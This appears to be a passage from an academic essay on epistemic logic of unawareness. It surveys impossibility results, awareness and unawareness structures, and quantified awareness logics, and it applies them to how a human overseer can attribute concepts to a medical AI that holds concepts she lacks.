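# Attributing unawareness to AI systems that have concepts their human modelers lack

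## What it means to be unaware, and who decides what there is to be aware of

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, an agent is *unaware* of a proposition when it cannot conceive of it. An uncertain agent, by contrast, can conceive of the proposition but does not know whether it is true. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes unawareness as a lack of conception and uncertainty as a lack of information. Computer scientists and economists have built models of unawareness since the 1980s, for machines with limited reasoning and for people who sign contracts without foreseeing everything that could go wrong. In these models, being aware of a proposition means having the concepts it requires, and does not imply consciousness.

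The person who builds such a model, the *modeler*, decides at the outset which basic statements it contains. That decision causes no trouble when the modeler has every concept the agent has. It becomes awkward with AI systems, which form their own categories in training and may form some that nobody has a word for. An *overseer*, such as a doctor, auditor or engineer who has to judge the conduct of such a system, must describe it in a vocabulary that may leave out part of what the system can represent. The system may also lack concepts that the overseer has. What can the overseer justifiably say the system is aware or unaware of?

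### Unawareness and its neighbours

Economists have long separated risk, where a decision maker can list the relevant contingencies and assign them probabilities, from ambiguity, where the list is complete but the probabilities are hard to assign. Schipper adds unawareness, where the list is incomplete. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who contracts to have a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations will forbid the driveway he has planned. He does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say he *knows that he does not know* about them, because he would have to have thought of them to know that.

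Being unaware of something is different from having a word for it without understanding it. A doctor fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS, in that the possibility of such a disease had never entered her mind. If somebody had asked her what AIDS was, she would have had the word without understanding it, and she would have known at once that she did not know what it meant.

Being unaware of a proposition also differs from giving it probability zero. Someone who is sure that a patient will not relapse assigns probability 0 to relapse and 1 to no relapse, and bets accordingly. A person with no concept of relapse assigns no probability to either, because anyone who can think of a proposition can also think of its negation. Schipper (2009) showed that a decision maker is unaware of an event exactly when, in her choices, she treats both the event and its negation as "null", that is, as irrelevant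 to what she picks.

People probably confuse unawareness most often with failure to draw an inference. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (Fritz and Lederman, 2016) distinguishes attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. Only a lack of concepts is unawareness in the sense at issue here. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory did not attend to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night-time, although he had every concept he needed. If he were given an enormous tautology built from that one sentence with "not" and "and", he might fail to work out that it is true, but he would still have the concepts. Similarly, a medical AI that represents two test results but fails to combine them has reasoned badly, which does not show that it is unaware of anything.

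### States, events and knowledge

A formal model starts from *primitive propositions*, which are statements that contain no other statements. Let p stand for "the patient will relapse" and r for "the patient wants to stop treatment". The set {p, r} is a *vocabulary*, and a modeler can build compound statements from it with "not", "and", "knows that" and "is aware that". Most of the literature assumes that an agent is aware of a compound statement exactly when the agent is aware of every primitive proposition in it. This rule usefully separates missing concepts from poor reasoning, but Schipper (2014) acknowledges in *Awareness* that it is a substantive assumption, since a person can hold several thoughts and still be unable to connect them.

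A *state* is a complete description of how things might be, as detailed as the vocabulary allows. With p and r there are four states, which combine relapse or no relapse with wanting or not wanting to stop. The *state space*, S, is the set of all states, and an *event* is any set of states. The event that the patient will relapse is the pair of states in which p is true. The negation of an event E, written ¬E, contains every state outside E. S itself is the event that must happen, so it represents every tautology.

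To represent what an agent knows, the modeler assigns to each state s a *possibility set* P(s), which contains the states the agent cannot rule out when s is the true one. The agent knows E at s when every state in P(s) lies in E. This gives the *knowledge operator*:

K(E) = {s ∈ S : P(s) ⊆ E}

K(E) is itself an event, so one can apply K again. K(¬K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that she does not know E. Suppose a patient has told his doctor that he wants to stop treatment (r), and she has no idea whether he will relapse (p). Her possibility set contains the two states in which r is true, so she knows r, does not know p, and knows that she does not know p. This is ordinary uncertainty. Whenever the possibility sets divide the space into separate blocks, an agent who does not know an event knows that she does not know it.

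To allow for unawareness, some economists let the blocks overlap. Dekel and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes's friend Watson. In state a there is a human intruder and the dog barks; in state b there is a dog intruder and the cat howls; in state c there is no intruder and no noise. Watson understands the noises but infers nothing from the silence, so P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c he does not know that there is a human intruder. He also does not know that he does not know it, since he knows that only at b. The same is true at every higher level: at c he has no knowledge about {a}, which looks much like unawareness.

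If U(E) is the set of states at which Watson has no knowledge of E at any level, then U({a}) = {c}. But U({c}) is empty, because Watson always knows that he does not know {c}. So at c he is unaware of the human intruder, yet aware that he is unaware of the human intruder. This is a problem because he might reasonably suspect that he has missed something, but he cannot be aware of exactly what.

### The impossibility theorem

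Dekel and colleagues went on to prove that the Watson model fails for a general reason. They did not define unawareness through knowledge. They allowed any operator U, where U(E) is the set of states at which the agent is unaware of E, provided it meets three conditions:

- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that she does not know it.
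- **KU introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. The agent never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
- **AU reflection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E. (The 1998 paper has "AU introspection" for this.)

They add to these a condition on knowledge called **necessitation**, K(S) = S, which means that at every state the agent knows S, the event that always holds. Any model with possibility sets satisfies it automatically, since P(s) is always a subset of S. The proof then takes four lines.

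1. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). This is AU reflection.
2. U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))). This is the second half of plausibility, with the event U(E) in the place of E.
3. ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S). By KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so its negation is the whole space.
4. ¬K(S) = ∅. By necessitation K(S) is the whole space, so its negation is empty.

Hence U(E) is empty for every E, and the agent is aware of everything at every state. Weaker conditions do not help much. If we replace necessitation with monotonicity (if E implies F, then knowing E implies knowing F), an agent who is unaware of even one event knows nothing. If we require only that an agent who is aware of a proposition knows the obvious tautologies about it, an agent who is unaware of one event is unaware of every event and knows nothing.

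Dekel and colleagues observe that states in an ordinary model serve as both the analyst's and the agent's descriptions of how the world might be. If an agent is unaware of a proposition, its states ought to be less complete than the analyst's, with that proposition neither true nor false in them. An ordinary state space doesn't allow this. An overseer who describes an AI by the four states over {p, r}, with a possibility set at each, has therefore already given the AI a full grasp of r, even if she didn't mean to.

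Some authors keep the single state space and give up necessitation. *Knowing that you do not know everything* (2026) uses K(S), the set of states at which the agent knows the whole space, in place of an awareness set. *On the state-space model of unawareness* (Rathke 2023) excludes from K(S) the states at which the agent is unaware of something. But the 2026 proposal keeps monotonicity, so it has the known drawback that the agent knows nothing at any state outside K(S).

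### Which states the axioms must govern

Fritz and Lederman accept the proof but dispute how widely it applies. They call a state *real* if it represents a situation the modeler wants to describe, and *subjective* if it helps specify what the agent knows or is aware of at a real state. A state can be both, but need not be. Suppose a coin has landed heads, the agent has not seen it, and the modeler cares only about this situation. The model still needs a state where the coin landed tails to represent the agent's ignorance, but what holds at that state is not a prediction about anyone. Likewise, a modeler who wants to describe rational people who think one another irrational must include states in which those people are irrational.

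The 1998 theorem requires the three conditions on unawareness to hold at every state, but the arguments for them support them only at real states. Dekel and colleagues themselves suggest a remedy in which ordinary logic breaks down at subjective states. If "p or not p" can fail at those states, then KU introspection, one of the three conditions, could presumably fail there too.

There is even an argument that KU introspection has to fail somewhere. Suppose the agent is unaware of E at a real state. By AU reflection, she is unaware of being unaware of E. By plausibility, she then does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. Modelers represent a person as not knowing something by including, among the states she considers possible, one where it is false. Here that must be a state where she *does* know that she is unaware of E, which violates KU introspection.

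Three states are enough for a working example. Let α be real and let ω₁ and ω₂ be subjective. At α the agent can rule out neither ω₁ nor ω₂, while at ω₁ and ω₂ she knows which state obtains. Let E be {α, ω₁}, and let her be unaware of E at α and ω₁ but aware of it at ω₂, so that U(E) is also {α, ω₁}. All three conditions hold at α, and necessitation holds at every state. At ω₁, however, she knows that she is unaware of E, so K(U(E)) is {ω₁} rather than empty. Line 3 of the proof therefore fails, and the proof no longer rules out her unawareness at α.

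I think this refutes the slogan that ordinary state spaces preclude unawareness.

It is harder to say whether such a space can represent missing *concepts*, and Fritz and Lederman prove an impossibility result of their own about this. They assume that whoever is aware of ¬E is aware of E, and that whoever is aware of a conjunction is aware of both conjuncts. If an agent is aware of some event E, she is also aware of S, the set of all states, because E is the same set as "E and S". She is then aware of the empty set, because S is its negation. The empty set is the same set as "∅ and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event. The argument works within a single state, so restricting the axioms to real states does not block it.

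They avoid this by denying the assumption about conjunctions. "There is a black hole and there is no black hole" describes the same event as "there is a sheep and there is no sheep", namely the empty set, and a person can conceive of that event without any concept of a black hole. The reasoning is sound if events are just sets of states. But it gives up the rule that awareness of a compound requires awareness of its parts, and that rule ties awareness to a vocabulary. Keeping the rule in a single ordinary state space would leave an agent aware of everything or of nothing, so a modeler who wants to record which concepts a system has needs something finer than sets of states.

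### Awareness structures and their author

Sentences are finer. More than a decade before the theorem, Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, were looking for logics that suit people or machines who do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. In one of those logics an agent must be aware of a concept before having beliefs about it. The model that grew out of this work, the *awareness structure*, keeps one set of states and adds, at each state, a list of the formulas that each agent is aware of. It has two notions of knowledge:

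- An agent *implicitly knows* a formula when the formula is true at every state the agent considers possible.
- An agent *explicitly knows* a formula when the agent implicitly knows it and the formula is on the agent's list.

Explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness. To make the lists represent missing concepts, the modeler adds two restrictions. First, a formula is on the list exactly when all its primitive propositions are. Second, the list stays the same across all states the agent considers possible, so that agents know what they are aware of.

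The theorem does not apply to the structure because of the lists. "p or not p" and "r or not r" are true at the same states, so an ordinary model cannot distinguish them. In an awareness structure, an agent with p but not r on its list explicitly knows the first but not the second.

People disagree about how to understand implicit knowledge. In these structures, an agent who is unaware of r implicitly knows that it is unaware of r, which Schipper finds hard to interpret. He compares implicit knowledge without awareness to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity while being unaware of it. Some authors read implicit knowledge as what an agent would know on becoming aware, but Schipper objects that becoming aware might change what else the agent knows. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) revises the definition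 so that implicit knowledge plus awareness no longer guarantees explicit knowledge. In its example, whether geometry students reach an answer depends on whether they are aware of facts they have learned. Their difficulty seems to be more about applying knowledge than about lacking concepts.

In *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures*, Belardinelli and Schipper (2023) present the dispute as a dinner conversation. Their computer scientist defends implicit knowledge by arguing that the designer of a distributed system may have a good idea of what information it contains and just need a model to represent it. This defence is reasonable when the designer chose the system's concepts, but it is weaker for a neural network, because engineers choose the training procedure and don't directly choose the concepts the network learns.

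The states in an awareness structure are an outside analyst's descriptions, as a trading example in Schipper shows. A firm's shares are worth $100 each. The owner has thought of a possible lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, and a potential buyer has thought of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's contingency. The awareness structure has four states, each specifying whether the lawsuit occurs and whether the innovation occurs. If the buyer were shown this structure, she would learn about the lawsuit and lose the unawareness that the structure represents. A version written from her point of view would have to leave out everything about the lawsuit. Belardinelli and Schipper say that agents could use such a structure to analyse their own situation only if all of them were aware of everything. An agent in an awareness structure can therefore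 be unaware only of things that the analyst has thought to include.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) instead uses many state spaces, which can be thought of as one for each vocabulary. Its *unawareness structure* orders the spaces from poorer to richer and links them by projections, which map each state in a richer space to what remains after erasing everything the poorer vocabulary cannot express. If an agent's possibility set lies in a poorer space than the true state, the agent is unaware of whatever that space cannot express. Given suitable conditions on the possibility sets, the space containing the agent's possibility set and the spaces below it serve as the agent's picture of the situation, though the structure as a whole is still the analyst's.

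### A medical AI and its overseer

Suppose the doctor with the vocabulary {p, r} oversees a medical AI. The AI represents p, "the patient will relapse", as she does. It has no concept of what patients want, so r is a *human-only concept*. From its training on scans, however, it has acquired a concept q, of a scan pattern for which doctors have no concept, and q is an *AI-only concept*. The AI's vocabulary is {p, q}. Each primitive proposition doubles the number of states:

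| Vocabulary | Whose it is | Number of states | What a state settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, r} | neither party's | 8 | relapse, scan pattern, wish to stop |
| {p, q} | the AI's | 4 | relapse, scan pattern |
| {p, r} | the overseer's | 4 | relapse, wish to stop |
| {p} | shared | 2 | relapse |

Every state in the AI's space corresponds to two in the full space, one with r true and one with r false. If the AI is uncertain about p, its possibility set contains states with relapse and states without, and another scan may resolve the uncertainty. No scan will settle r for it, because none of its four states specifies whether r is true. The overseer is likewise unaware of q, so two patients who differ only in the scan pattern correspond to the same state in her space.

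Nobody in the hospital example could write down the eight-state space, because the AI lacks r and the overseer lacks q. A reader can follow the example only because the letter q and the words "scan pattern" stand in for a concept that the reader also lacks, much as the doctor of fifty years earlier could have heard the word "AIDS" without having the concept. In the trading example, an analyst can conceive of both the lawsuit and the innovation, but the hospital has no such person, so the overseer must do the modeling herself.

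How far she gets depends on how the two vocabularies lie.

**The AI's vocabulary lies inside the overseer's.** Suppose the AI has only {p}. The overseer can then write an awareness structure with her four states, putting p on the AI's list and leaving r off. This structure correctly represents the AI's unawareness of r and includes every concept the AI has. She is the kind of outside analyst that awareness structures presuppose.

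**The AI's vocabulary contains the overseer's.** Suppose the AI has the vocabulary {p, q, r}. The overseer's structure still has four states, and it correctly lists p and r as things the AI is aware of. But the structure represents the AI as aware of everything there is to be aware of, just as it would a system with the vocabulary {p, r}, and cannot represent that the AI is aware of more than the overseer is.

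**Each vocabulary contains a concept the other lacks.** This is true of the medical AI as first described, which has {p, q} while its overseer has {p, r}, and of the owner and the buyer of the firm. The overseer can record that the AI is unaware of r, but she cannot record that it is aware of q unless she can speak of concepts without naming them, for example with formulas that quantify over propositions. Otherwise, she lists only p for the AI, and her structure is identical to the one she would write for a system whose only concept is relapse.

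## The view that attribution reaches only as far as the modeler's vocabulary

In the hospital example, the overseer's awareness structure left out q because q was not in her vocabulary, so she could not list it. An unawareness structure has the same limit, even though it can show how a situation looks to people who each lack different concepts. One response is to accept this limit as a fact about attribution in general and hold that "the system is unaware of X" makes sense only when the modeler can state X.

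### Why someone would hold this view

Unawareness is always unawareness of something. To write "the AI is unaware of r", a modeler has to specify r, and she can only specify a proposition she can conceive of. If she writes "the AI is unaware of something or other", it is hard to see what in the AI's behaviour would show whether she is right.

Tests for unawareness have the same requirement. In the dinner conversation that Belardinelli and Schipper wrote, the computer scientist doubts that anybody can test what a person is unaware of, because asking about a contingency makes the person aware of it. The economist replies that one can offer her contracts that differ only in what they pay if the contingency occurs, and others that differ only in what they pay if it does not. If neither difference affects her choices, the economist says, she must be unaware of the contingency. This method keeps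 the contingency hidden from the subject, but the experimenter still has to be able to describe it to write the contracts.

The overseer also can't judge that the AI has the concept q and that she lacks it. She would need q to make that judgement, so it would be false that she lacks it.

*A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) has as its epigraph Wittgenstein's remark that the limits of my language mean the limits of my world. In the paper, this remark applies to the agents being modeled, but on the view considered here it also applies to the modeler.

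### Spaces, projections and events

The hospital example has three primitive propositions: p (the patient will relapse), q (the scan shows the pattern) and r (the patient wants to stop treatment). An unawareness structure for them has eight state spaces, one for each subset of {p, q, r}. One space is above another, meaning at least as expressive, when its vocabulary includes the other's. The spaces form a *lattice*, meaning that any collection of them has a least expressive space above them all and a most expressive space below them all. For the {p, q} and {p, r} spaces, these are the {p, q, r} space and the {p} space. If each state specifies only the truth values of primitive propositions, there are 27 states in total, because each proposition can be true, false or missing.

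A *projection* maps each state of a richer space to a state of a poorer one by erasing whatever the poorer one cannot express. Every state of the poorer space is the projection of at least one richer state. Erasing q and then r gives the same result as erasing both at once. "Relapse, pattern, wants to stop" and "relapse, no pattern, wants to stop" both project to "relapse, wants to stop" in the overseer's space. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (2013) connects this with the statistician Leonard Savage's observation that a state of a smaller world corresponds to a set of states of a larger one.

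An *event* is defined by a base space S and a set D of states in S. The event, written D↑, contains D and every state in a richer space that projects into D. The event that the patient will relapse has the {p} space as its base. It contains nine states, and its negation contains another nine. The remaining nine states are in spaces that lack p, so relapse is neither true nor false in them. Heifetz and colleagues say that any truth value in those states would have to be a third one, which they call "mu".

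Contradictions also have base spaces. A contradiction about black holes and one about sheep are different empty events here because they have different bases, whereas in a single state space they would be the same event. This is how the structure keeps the rule that awareness of a compound requires awareness of its parts.

### Awareness and the conditions on it

Each agent has a possibility set Π(ω) at every state ω, much as in the ordinary model. If S(E) is the base space of E, then S(E)↑ contains all the states at which E is expressible, and the operators are:

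K(E) = {ω : Π(ω) ⊆ E}

A(E) = {ω : Π(ω) ⊆ S(E)↑}

U(E) = ¬A(E)

An agent is aware of an event, in other words, when the states she considers possible are detailed enough to express it. (If no state qualifies, K(E) or A(E) is the empty event with base S(E).) Five conditions make the possibility sets behave sensibly across the lattice:

- **Confinement:** Π(ω) lies inside a single space, which is no more expressive than the space containing ω.
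- **Generalized reflexivity:** the projection of ω to that space is in Π(ω), so the agent never rules out the truth, as far as she can express it.
- **Stationarity:** the agent has the same possibility set at every state in Π(ω).
- **Projections preserve ignorance:** if ω′ is a projection of ω, then Π(ω)↑ ⊆ Π(ω′)↑. At ω′ the agent knows nothing that she does not know at ω, and is aware of nothing that she is unaware of at ω.
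- **Projections preserve knowledge:** if ω′ is the projection of ω to a space no more expressive than the one containing Π(ω), then Π(ω′) is the projection of Π(ω) to that space.

In *Awareness Logic*, Belardinelli and Rendsvig (2021) explain the last two conditions as meaning that an agent at a projected state does not "miraculously" learn or become aware of anything new, and can still "recall" anything she knew that can still be expressed.

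*KU introspection* (no agent knows of a particular event that she is unaware of it) now follows from the model. Schipper gives a lemma that A(E) has the same base space as E, so its negation U(E) does too. Suppose an agent knew U(E). Every state she considers possible could then express E, so she would be aware of E. But what an agent knows is true, so she would also be unaware of E, which is a contradiction. The four-line impossibility proof for ordinary state spaces yields only a trivial result here, that U(E) is a subset of U(E).

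The lemma also supports the view about attribution. "The AI is aware of q" has the same base space as q, so anyone who is unaware of q is unaware of the AI's awareness of q. Heifetz and colleagues prove this for any two agents and any event. An overseer who is unaware of q therefore neither denies that the AI is aware of q nor wonders whether it is.

### What the overseer finds in her own space

The overseer's own model of the situation consists of the {p, r}, {p}, {r} and empty spaces, which contain nine of the 27 states. To find what she attributes to the AI, we look at the AI's possibility sets at those states. We derived the next two results ourselves from the published conditions, rather than taking them from the literature.

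In the crossing case, the AI has {p, q}. Suppose its vocabulary is the same for every patient. Let ω be any state of the full space, ω′ its projection to the {p, r} space, and ω″ its projection to the {p} space.

1. By confinement, the AI's possibility set at ω′ lies in a space no more expressive than {p, r}. So the AI is not aware of q there.
2. The AI is unaware of r at ω. Since projections preserve ignorance, it is also unaware of r at ω′.
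3. The {p} space is less expressive than the AI's {p, q} space. Since projections preserve knowledge, the AI's possibility set at ω″ lies in the {p} space, so the AI is aware of p at ω″.
4. ω″ is also a projection of ω′. If the AI were unaware of p at ω′, it would have to be unaware of p at ω″ as well, which contradicts step 3. So the AI is aware of p at ω′.

Every state of the overseer's space is the projection of some full state, so this holds whichever states she considers possible. She correctly finds that the AI is unaware of r, and she can know this, because KU introspection only prevents agents from knowing about their own unawareness. But she finds the AI aware only of p, and so of fewer concepts than she has, even though each of them has two.

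In the second case the AI has {p, q, r}. Its possibility set at ω lies in the full space, so preservation of knowledge applies directly to ω′. The AI's possibility set at ω′ therefore lies in the {p, r} space, and the overseer finds the AI aware of p and r, as she is.

The same reasoning works for any two vocabularies: the overseer attributes to the AI whatever part of its vocabulary she shares.

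| AI's vocabulary | What an overseer with {p, r} attributes | How the AI looks beside her | How it really compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p} | {p} | aware of less | aware of less |
| {p, q} | {p} | aware of less | each has a concept the other lacks |
| {q} | nothing | aware of nothing | each has a concept the other lacks |
| {p, r} | {p, r} | equally aware | equally aware |
| {p, q, r} | {p, r} | equally aware | aware of more |

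The AI does not appear more aware than the overseer in any row, and it never could. An AI with a thousand concepts she lacks and none that she has would seem to her to be aware of nothing.

Schipper's version of the trading example contains a case of this. The owner and the buyer each place the other's possibility set in the lowest space, where neither the lawsuit nor the innovation can be expressed. Each therefore takes the other to be aware of neither, though each has thought of one of them. An AI that modeled its overseer in this way would find her aware of p alone, so in the crossing case each party sees the other as less aware.

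In the derivation, confinement and preservation of ignorance are enough to limit what the overseer attributes to the AI. Preservation of knowledge is needed only to ensure that she credits the AI with everything they share. Schipper mentions a variant by the economist Spyros Galanis that drops preservation of knowledge. The limit would still hold in that variant.

The model needs more states if the AI predicts relapse from the scan pattern. Suppose two patients will both relapse, but only one has the pattern, and the AI knows about the relapse only in that patient. Both patients project to the same state in the 27-state model, so preservation of knowledge requires the AI to know the same things about relapse in both. To avoid this, the {p} space must include one state where the patient will relapse and the AI knows it, and another where the patient will relapse and the AI does not know it.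 The two results still hold, because they depend only on which space each possibility set lies in. But the overseer would now find that the AI knows about some relapses and not others, and she might have no other way to distinguish the patients in her vocabulary.

### What a verdict of full awareness means

Suppose the hospital gives the overseer a list of every concept she thinks relevant to discharging a patient, and she establishes that the AI has all of them. This shows that the AI is aware of everything she can state, though she might report that it is fully aware of the situation. The result is useful if she is worried that the AI will ignore something she cares about, but it gives her no reason to think that the AI bases its decisions only on things she cares about.

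It is riskier for the modeler to report that the AI is less aware than she is. In the crossing case she would have good evidence for this, since she can name a concept the AI lacks and cannot name one that she lacks, but it would still be false. Her individual findings (that the AI is aware of p and unaware of r) are all correct, but she goes wrong by treating them together as if they covered everything.

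### Outside models and agents' own models

Belardinelli and Schipper give good reason to think that the cap is not just a feature of unawareness structures. Awareness structures take an outside view, for which they cite Fagin, Halpern and Moshe Vardi, who wrote in 1986 that this notion of knowledge is "external", meaning that a process cannot use it to answer questions and that it is meant for the designer's reasoning. Belardinelli and Schipper's economist complains that logicians give their agents a language but keep the models "stingily" for themselves, whereas in game theory any player can be a modeler.

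People disagree about whether unawareness structures also contain an outside view. Belardinelli and Rendsvig report an objection by Halpern and Leandro Rêgo that these structures have no objective state. *Preference-Based Unawareness* suggests reading the most expressive space as the objective one. Belardinelli and Rendsvig think this reading leaves out what an agent who is unaware of something could tell apart in the full vocabulary, because that agent's possibility set lies in a lower space.

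Belardinelli and Schipper fill this gap by adding a second, *implicit* possibility set at each state, in the same space as the state itself. The implicit set's projection to the agent's own space must equal the ordinary, explicit possibility set, but more than one implicit set can meet this condition. Suppose a patient will relapse and wants to stop treatment, and an AI whose only concept is relapse knows that the patient will relapse. The AI's implicit set might contain only the true state, in which case it implicitly knows what the patient wants, or it might also contain the state where the patient will relapse but wants to continue. Both sets fit the same explicit knowledge, so the modeler has to choose between them on other grounds.

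With implicit sets in place, Belardinelli and Schipper show how to convert each kind of model into the other. To turn an awareness structure into an unawareness structure:

1. Make a copy of the awareness structure for each smaller vocabulary. Each copy drops the missing propositions from its states and from the awareness lists, and preserves the relations of implicit knowledge.
2. Treat the copies as the spaces of a lattice and the maps between them as its projections.
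3. At each state, project the agent's implicit possibility set to the space for the agent's own vocabulary. The result is the explicit possibility set.

To go the other way, one keeps only the most expressive space. The agent's list at each state then contains every formula in the vocabulary of the space that held the agent's explicit possibility set. In both directions, every formula about awareness and both sorts of knowledge has the same truth value in the two models wherever it is defined.

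Neither conversion adds a primitive proposition. If the overseer writes an awareness structure with {p, r} and converts it, she gets a lattice with the {p, r} space at the top. Belardinelli and Rendsvig's alternative, which keeps uncertainty and unawareness separate, also starts from a model in the full vocabulary and derives the poorer ones from it. Belardinelli and Schipper define the maps between their copies to respect the same limit, requiring an agent's list in a smaller copy to be its original list cut down to the smaller vocabulary.

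Their work also supports the more reassuring half of the view. They prove that a formula in the smaller vocabulary is true at a state of the full model exactly when it is true at the corresponding state of the smaller copy. So an analyst who has q would not need to correct anything the overseer had said about p and r, provided the overseer's model was such a copy. It might not be, because the overseer could have misjudged the AI, for instance by concluding too quickly that it lacks r.

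### Who has the full vocabulary?

The cap in the hospital example does not apply to an analyst with {p, q, r}. She can state that the AI is aware of q, that the overseer is not, and that neither has every concept the other has. This is a serious problem for the strong form of the view, which says an attribution makes no sense if the modeler cannot state X. We can now say that the doctor of fifty years earlier was unaware of AIDS, and this was already true when none of her colleagues could have said it. Similarly, whether the AI has q does not depend on who is describing it. I think the view is right about what a particular modeler can attribute concept by concept, but wrong if it means there are no further facts about what the AI is aware of.

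The weaker claim would still matter if no one were ever in the analyst's position towards a real system, but some people are. An engineer who writes a program to schedule hospital beds chooses every field in its database. If there is no field for what patients want, and nothing else in the program stands for it, she can say both that the program is unaware of r and that her list of its concepts is complete. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi had this kind of designer in mind.

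A researcher who trains a small network on artificial data comes close to having the full vocabulary for its concepts. She knows every variable that went into the data, though the network may combine them in ways she has no word for. Under the rule that awareness of a compound requires only awareness of its parts, she still has the full vocabulary. In practice she might not recognise a very long combination if she came across it, so the rule somewhat overstates her awareness.

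Colleagues can help an overseer attribute more concepts to an AI, but there is still a limit. If a radiologist has a concept that the overseer lacks, the radiologist can check whether the AI has it. Their joint report will then cover both vocabularies, even if neither person understands all of it. It will still omit any concept that nobody in the hospital has.

Nobody is known to have the full vocabulary of a large network trained on scans. An overseer who happened to have it could not tell from her own model of the AI, because that model would look the same if the AI had further concepts. She would need other evidence that her list was complete, such as knowledge of how the system was built. The scheduling program's source code can provide this evidence because it names the program's fields, but the network's weights do not come with a list of concepts, even if engineers show her all of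 them.

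## The view that a modeler can attribute concepts without naming them

A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist usually believes that the oncologist is aware of things that could help the patient and that the family doctor has never thought of. She can't give an example, because anything she could name would be something she had thought of. Halpern and Rêgo (2018), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, describe a logic, dating from 2006, that can express what she knows. Their other example is an investor who puts his money in a fund because its managers are aware of things about the market that he is not.

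As Schipper notes, the models described so far cannot express whether an agent knows that she is unaware of *something*, because their languages contain no word for "something". If Halpern and Rêgo are right, the overseer in the hospital can say that the AI has a concept she lacks without having the concept q herself.

### Adding "something" and "everything" to the language

Halpern and Rêgo take the language of awareness structures and add variables that stand for formulas, together with "for every x" (∀x) and "there is an x" (∃x). Let A₁x mean that agent 1 is aware of x, and let X₁ mean that agent 1 explicitly knows what follows. If the family doctor is agent 1 and the oncologist is agent 2, the doctor's knowledge is:

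X₁ ∃x (A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x)

She knows that there is something the oncologist is aware of and she is not.

The variables range over formulas rather than events because an agent may be aware of only one of two formulas that are true at the same states. They range only over quantifier-free formulas because otherwise "every x is true" would be one of its own instances, and working out whether it was true would require already knowing the answer.

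The model of the investor (agent 1) and the broker (agent 2) has a single state. Let n stand for "the NASDAQ index is more likely to rise than to fall tomorrow" and e for "Amazon will announce a huge increase in earnings tomorrow". Both are true. The two awareness sets are:

- **Investor:** { n, ∃x(A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x) }
- **Broker:** { n, e, A₂e, ¬A₁e, A₂e ∧ ¬A₁e }

With only one state, each agent implicitly knows everything that is true there, so explicit knowledge depends only on the lists. Both agents explicitly know n. The broker also explicitly knows e, and knows that he is aware of e while the investor is not. The investor does not explicitly know e, but he explicitly knows that the broker is aware of something the investor is unaware of, because that sentence is true and is on his list.

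Oddly, the broker knows that he is aware of e and the investor is not, but he does not explicitly know that there is *something* he is aware of and the investor is not. The usual rule, that an agent is aware of a formula exactly when she is aware of all its primitive propositions, would correct this. But under that rule every agent is aware of "There is something I am unaware of", because it contains no primitive propositions. Halpern and Rêgo think this is unreasonable in many applications. They tried a weaker rule, but it made a difference only for agents who are aware of no primitive propositions. A medical AI whose only concepts are relapse and a scan pattern would still count as able to conceive that it lacks some concept, which is a strong assumption to make about a program that reads scans.

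Quantifiers also make the logic harder to compute with. Halpern and Rêgo prove that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of the language, whether it holds in all models.

### Knowing that there is something, and knowing what it is

A teacher who finds a broken window may know that one of her pupils broke it, although there is no pupil of whom she knows that he did. The family doctor's knowledge has the same structure. Compare:

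- X₁ ∃x (A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x): she knows that there is something the oncologist is aware of and she is not.
- ∃x X₁ (A₂x ∧ ¬A₁x): there is something of which she knows that the oncologist is aware of it and she is not.

A model can make the first sentence true by making the oncologist aware of different extra formulas in different states she considers possible, such as u in one and v in another. He is then aware of something extra in each state, but no single formula is extra in all of them.

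Under the usual rule, the second sentence can never be true. As in unawareness structures, nobody can know of a particular formula that she is unaware of it, because knowing this would require being aware of the formula.

An overseer would therefore need the concept q to judge that the AI has q and she lacks it, as the argument claims. But this only rules out judgements about q in particular. She can still judge that the AI has at least one concept she lacks.

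### Being unsure whether one has thought of everything

The 2006 logic has a serious flaw, which its inventors and two economists, Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung, noticed independently. An agent in it cannot be unsure whether she is aware of everything. Board and Chung, writing in the Journal of Mechanism and Institution Design's *Volume 7, Issue 1* (2022), give a short proof:

1. Suppose the doctor is unsure. Then she considers possible a state where her list contains every formula, and another where it does not.
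2. All states share one language, so "every formula" means the same at both. Her lists at the two states must therefore differ.
3. But agents know what they are aware of, so her list is the same at every state she considers possible. This contradicts step 2.

The flaw matters because this kind of doubt is common. Board and Chung mention a model in which a buyer and seller negotiate a contract without knowing whether somebody could think of a better design for the product. In another, an American founder drafts a bill of rights, aware of some rights and unsure whether there are others.

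*Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) repairs the logic by giving each state its own language. A formula is neither true nor false at a state whose language lacks a proposition in the formula. Everything on the doctor's list must belong to the language of every state she considers possible, but those languages may contain more. If her list is {p, r}, she can consider possible one state with the language {p, r}, where she is aware of everything, and another with the language {p, r, u}, where she is not, because her list is still {p, r}.

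Under standard assumptions, the quantifier-free part of the new logic obeys exactly the same axioms as unawareness structures. Halpern and Rêgo say it is unclear how unawareness structures could represent knowledge of unawareness directly. In those structures, the states an agent considers possible can express only what she is aware of, so they cannot express u.

### Unknown concepts as labels

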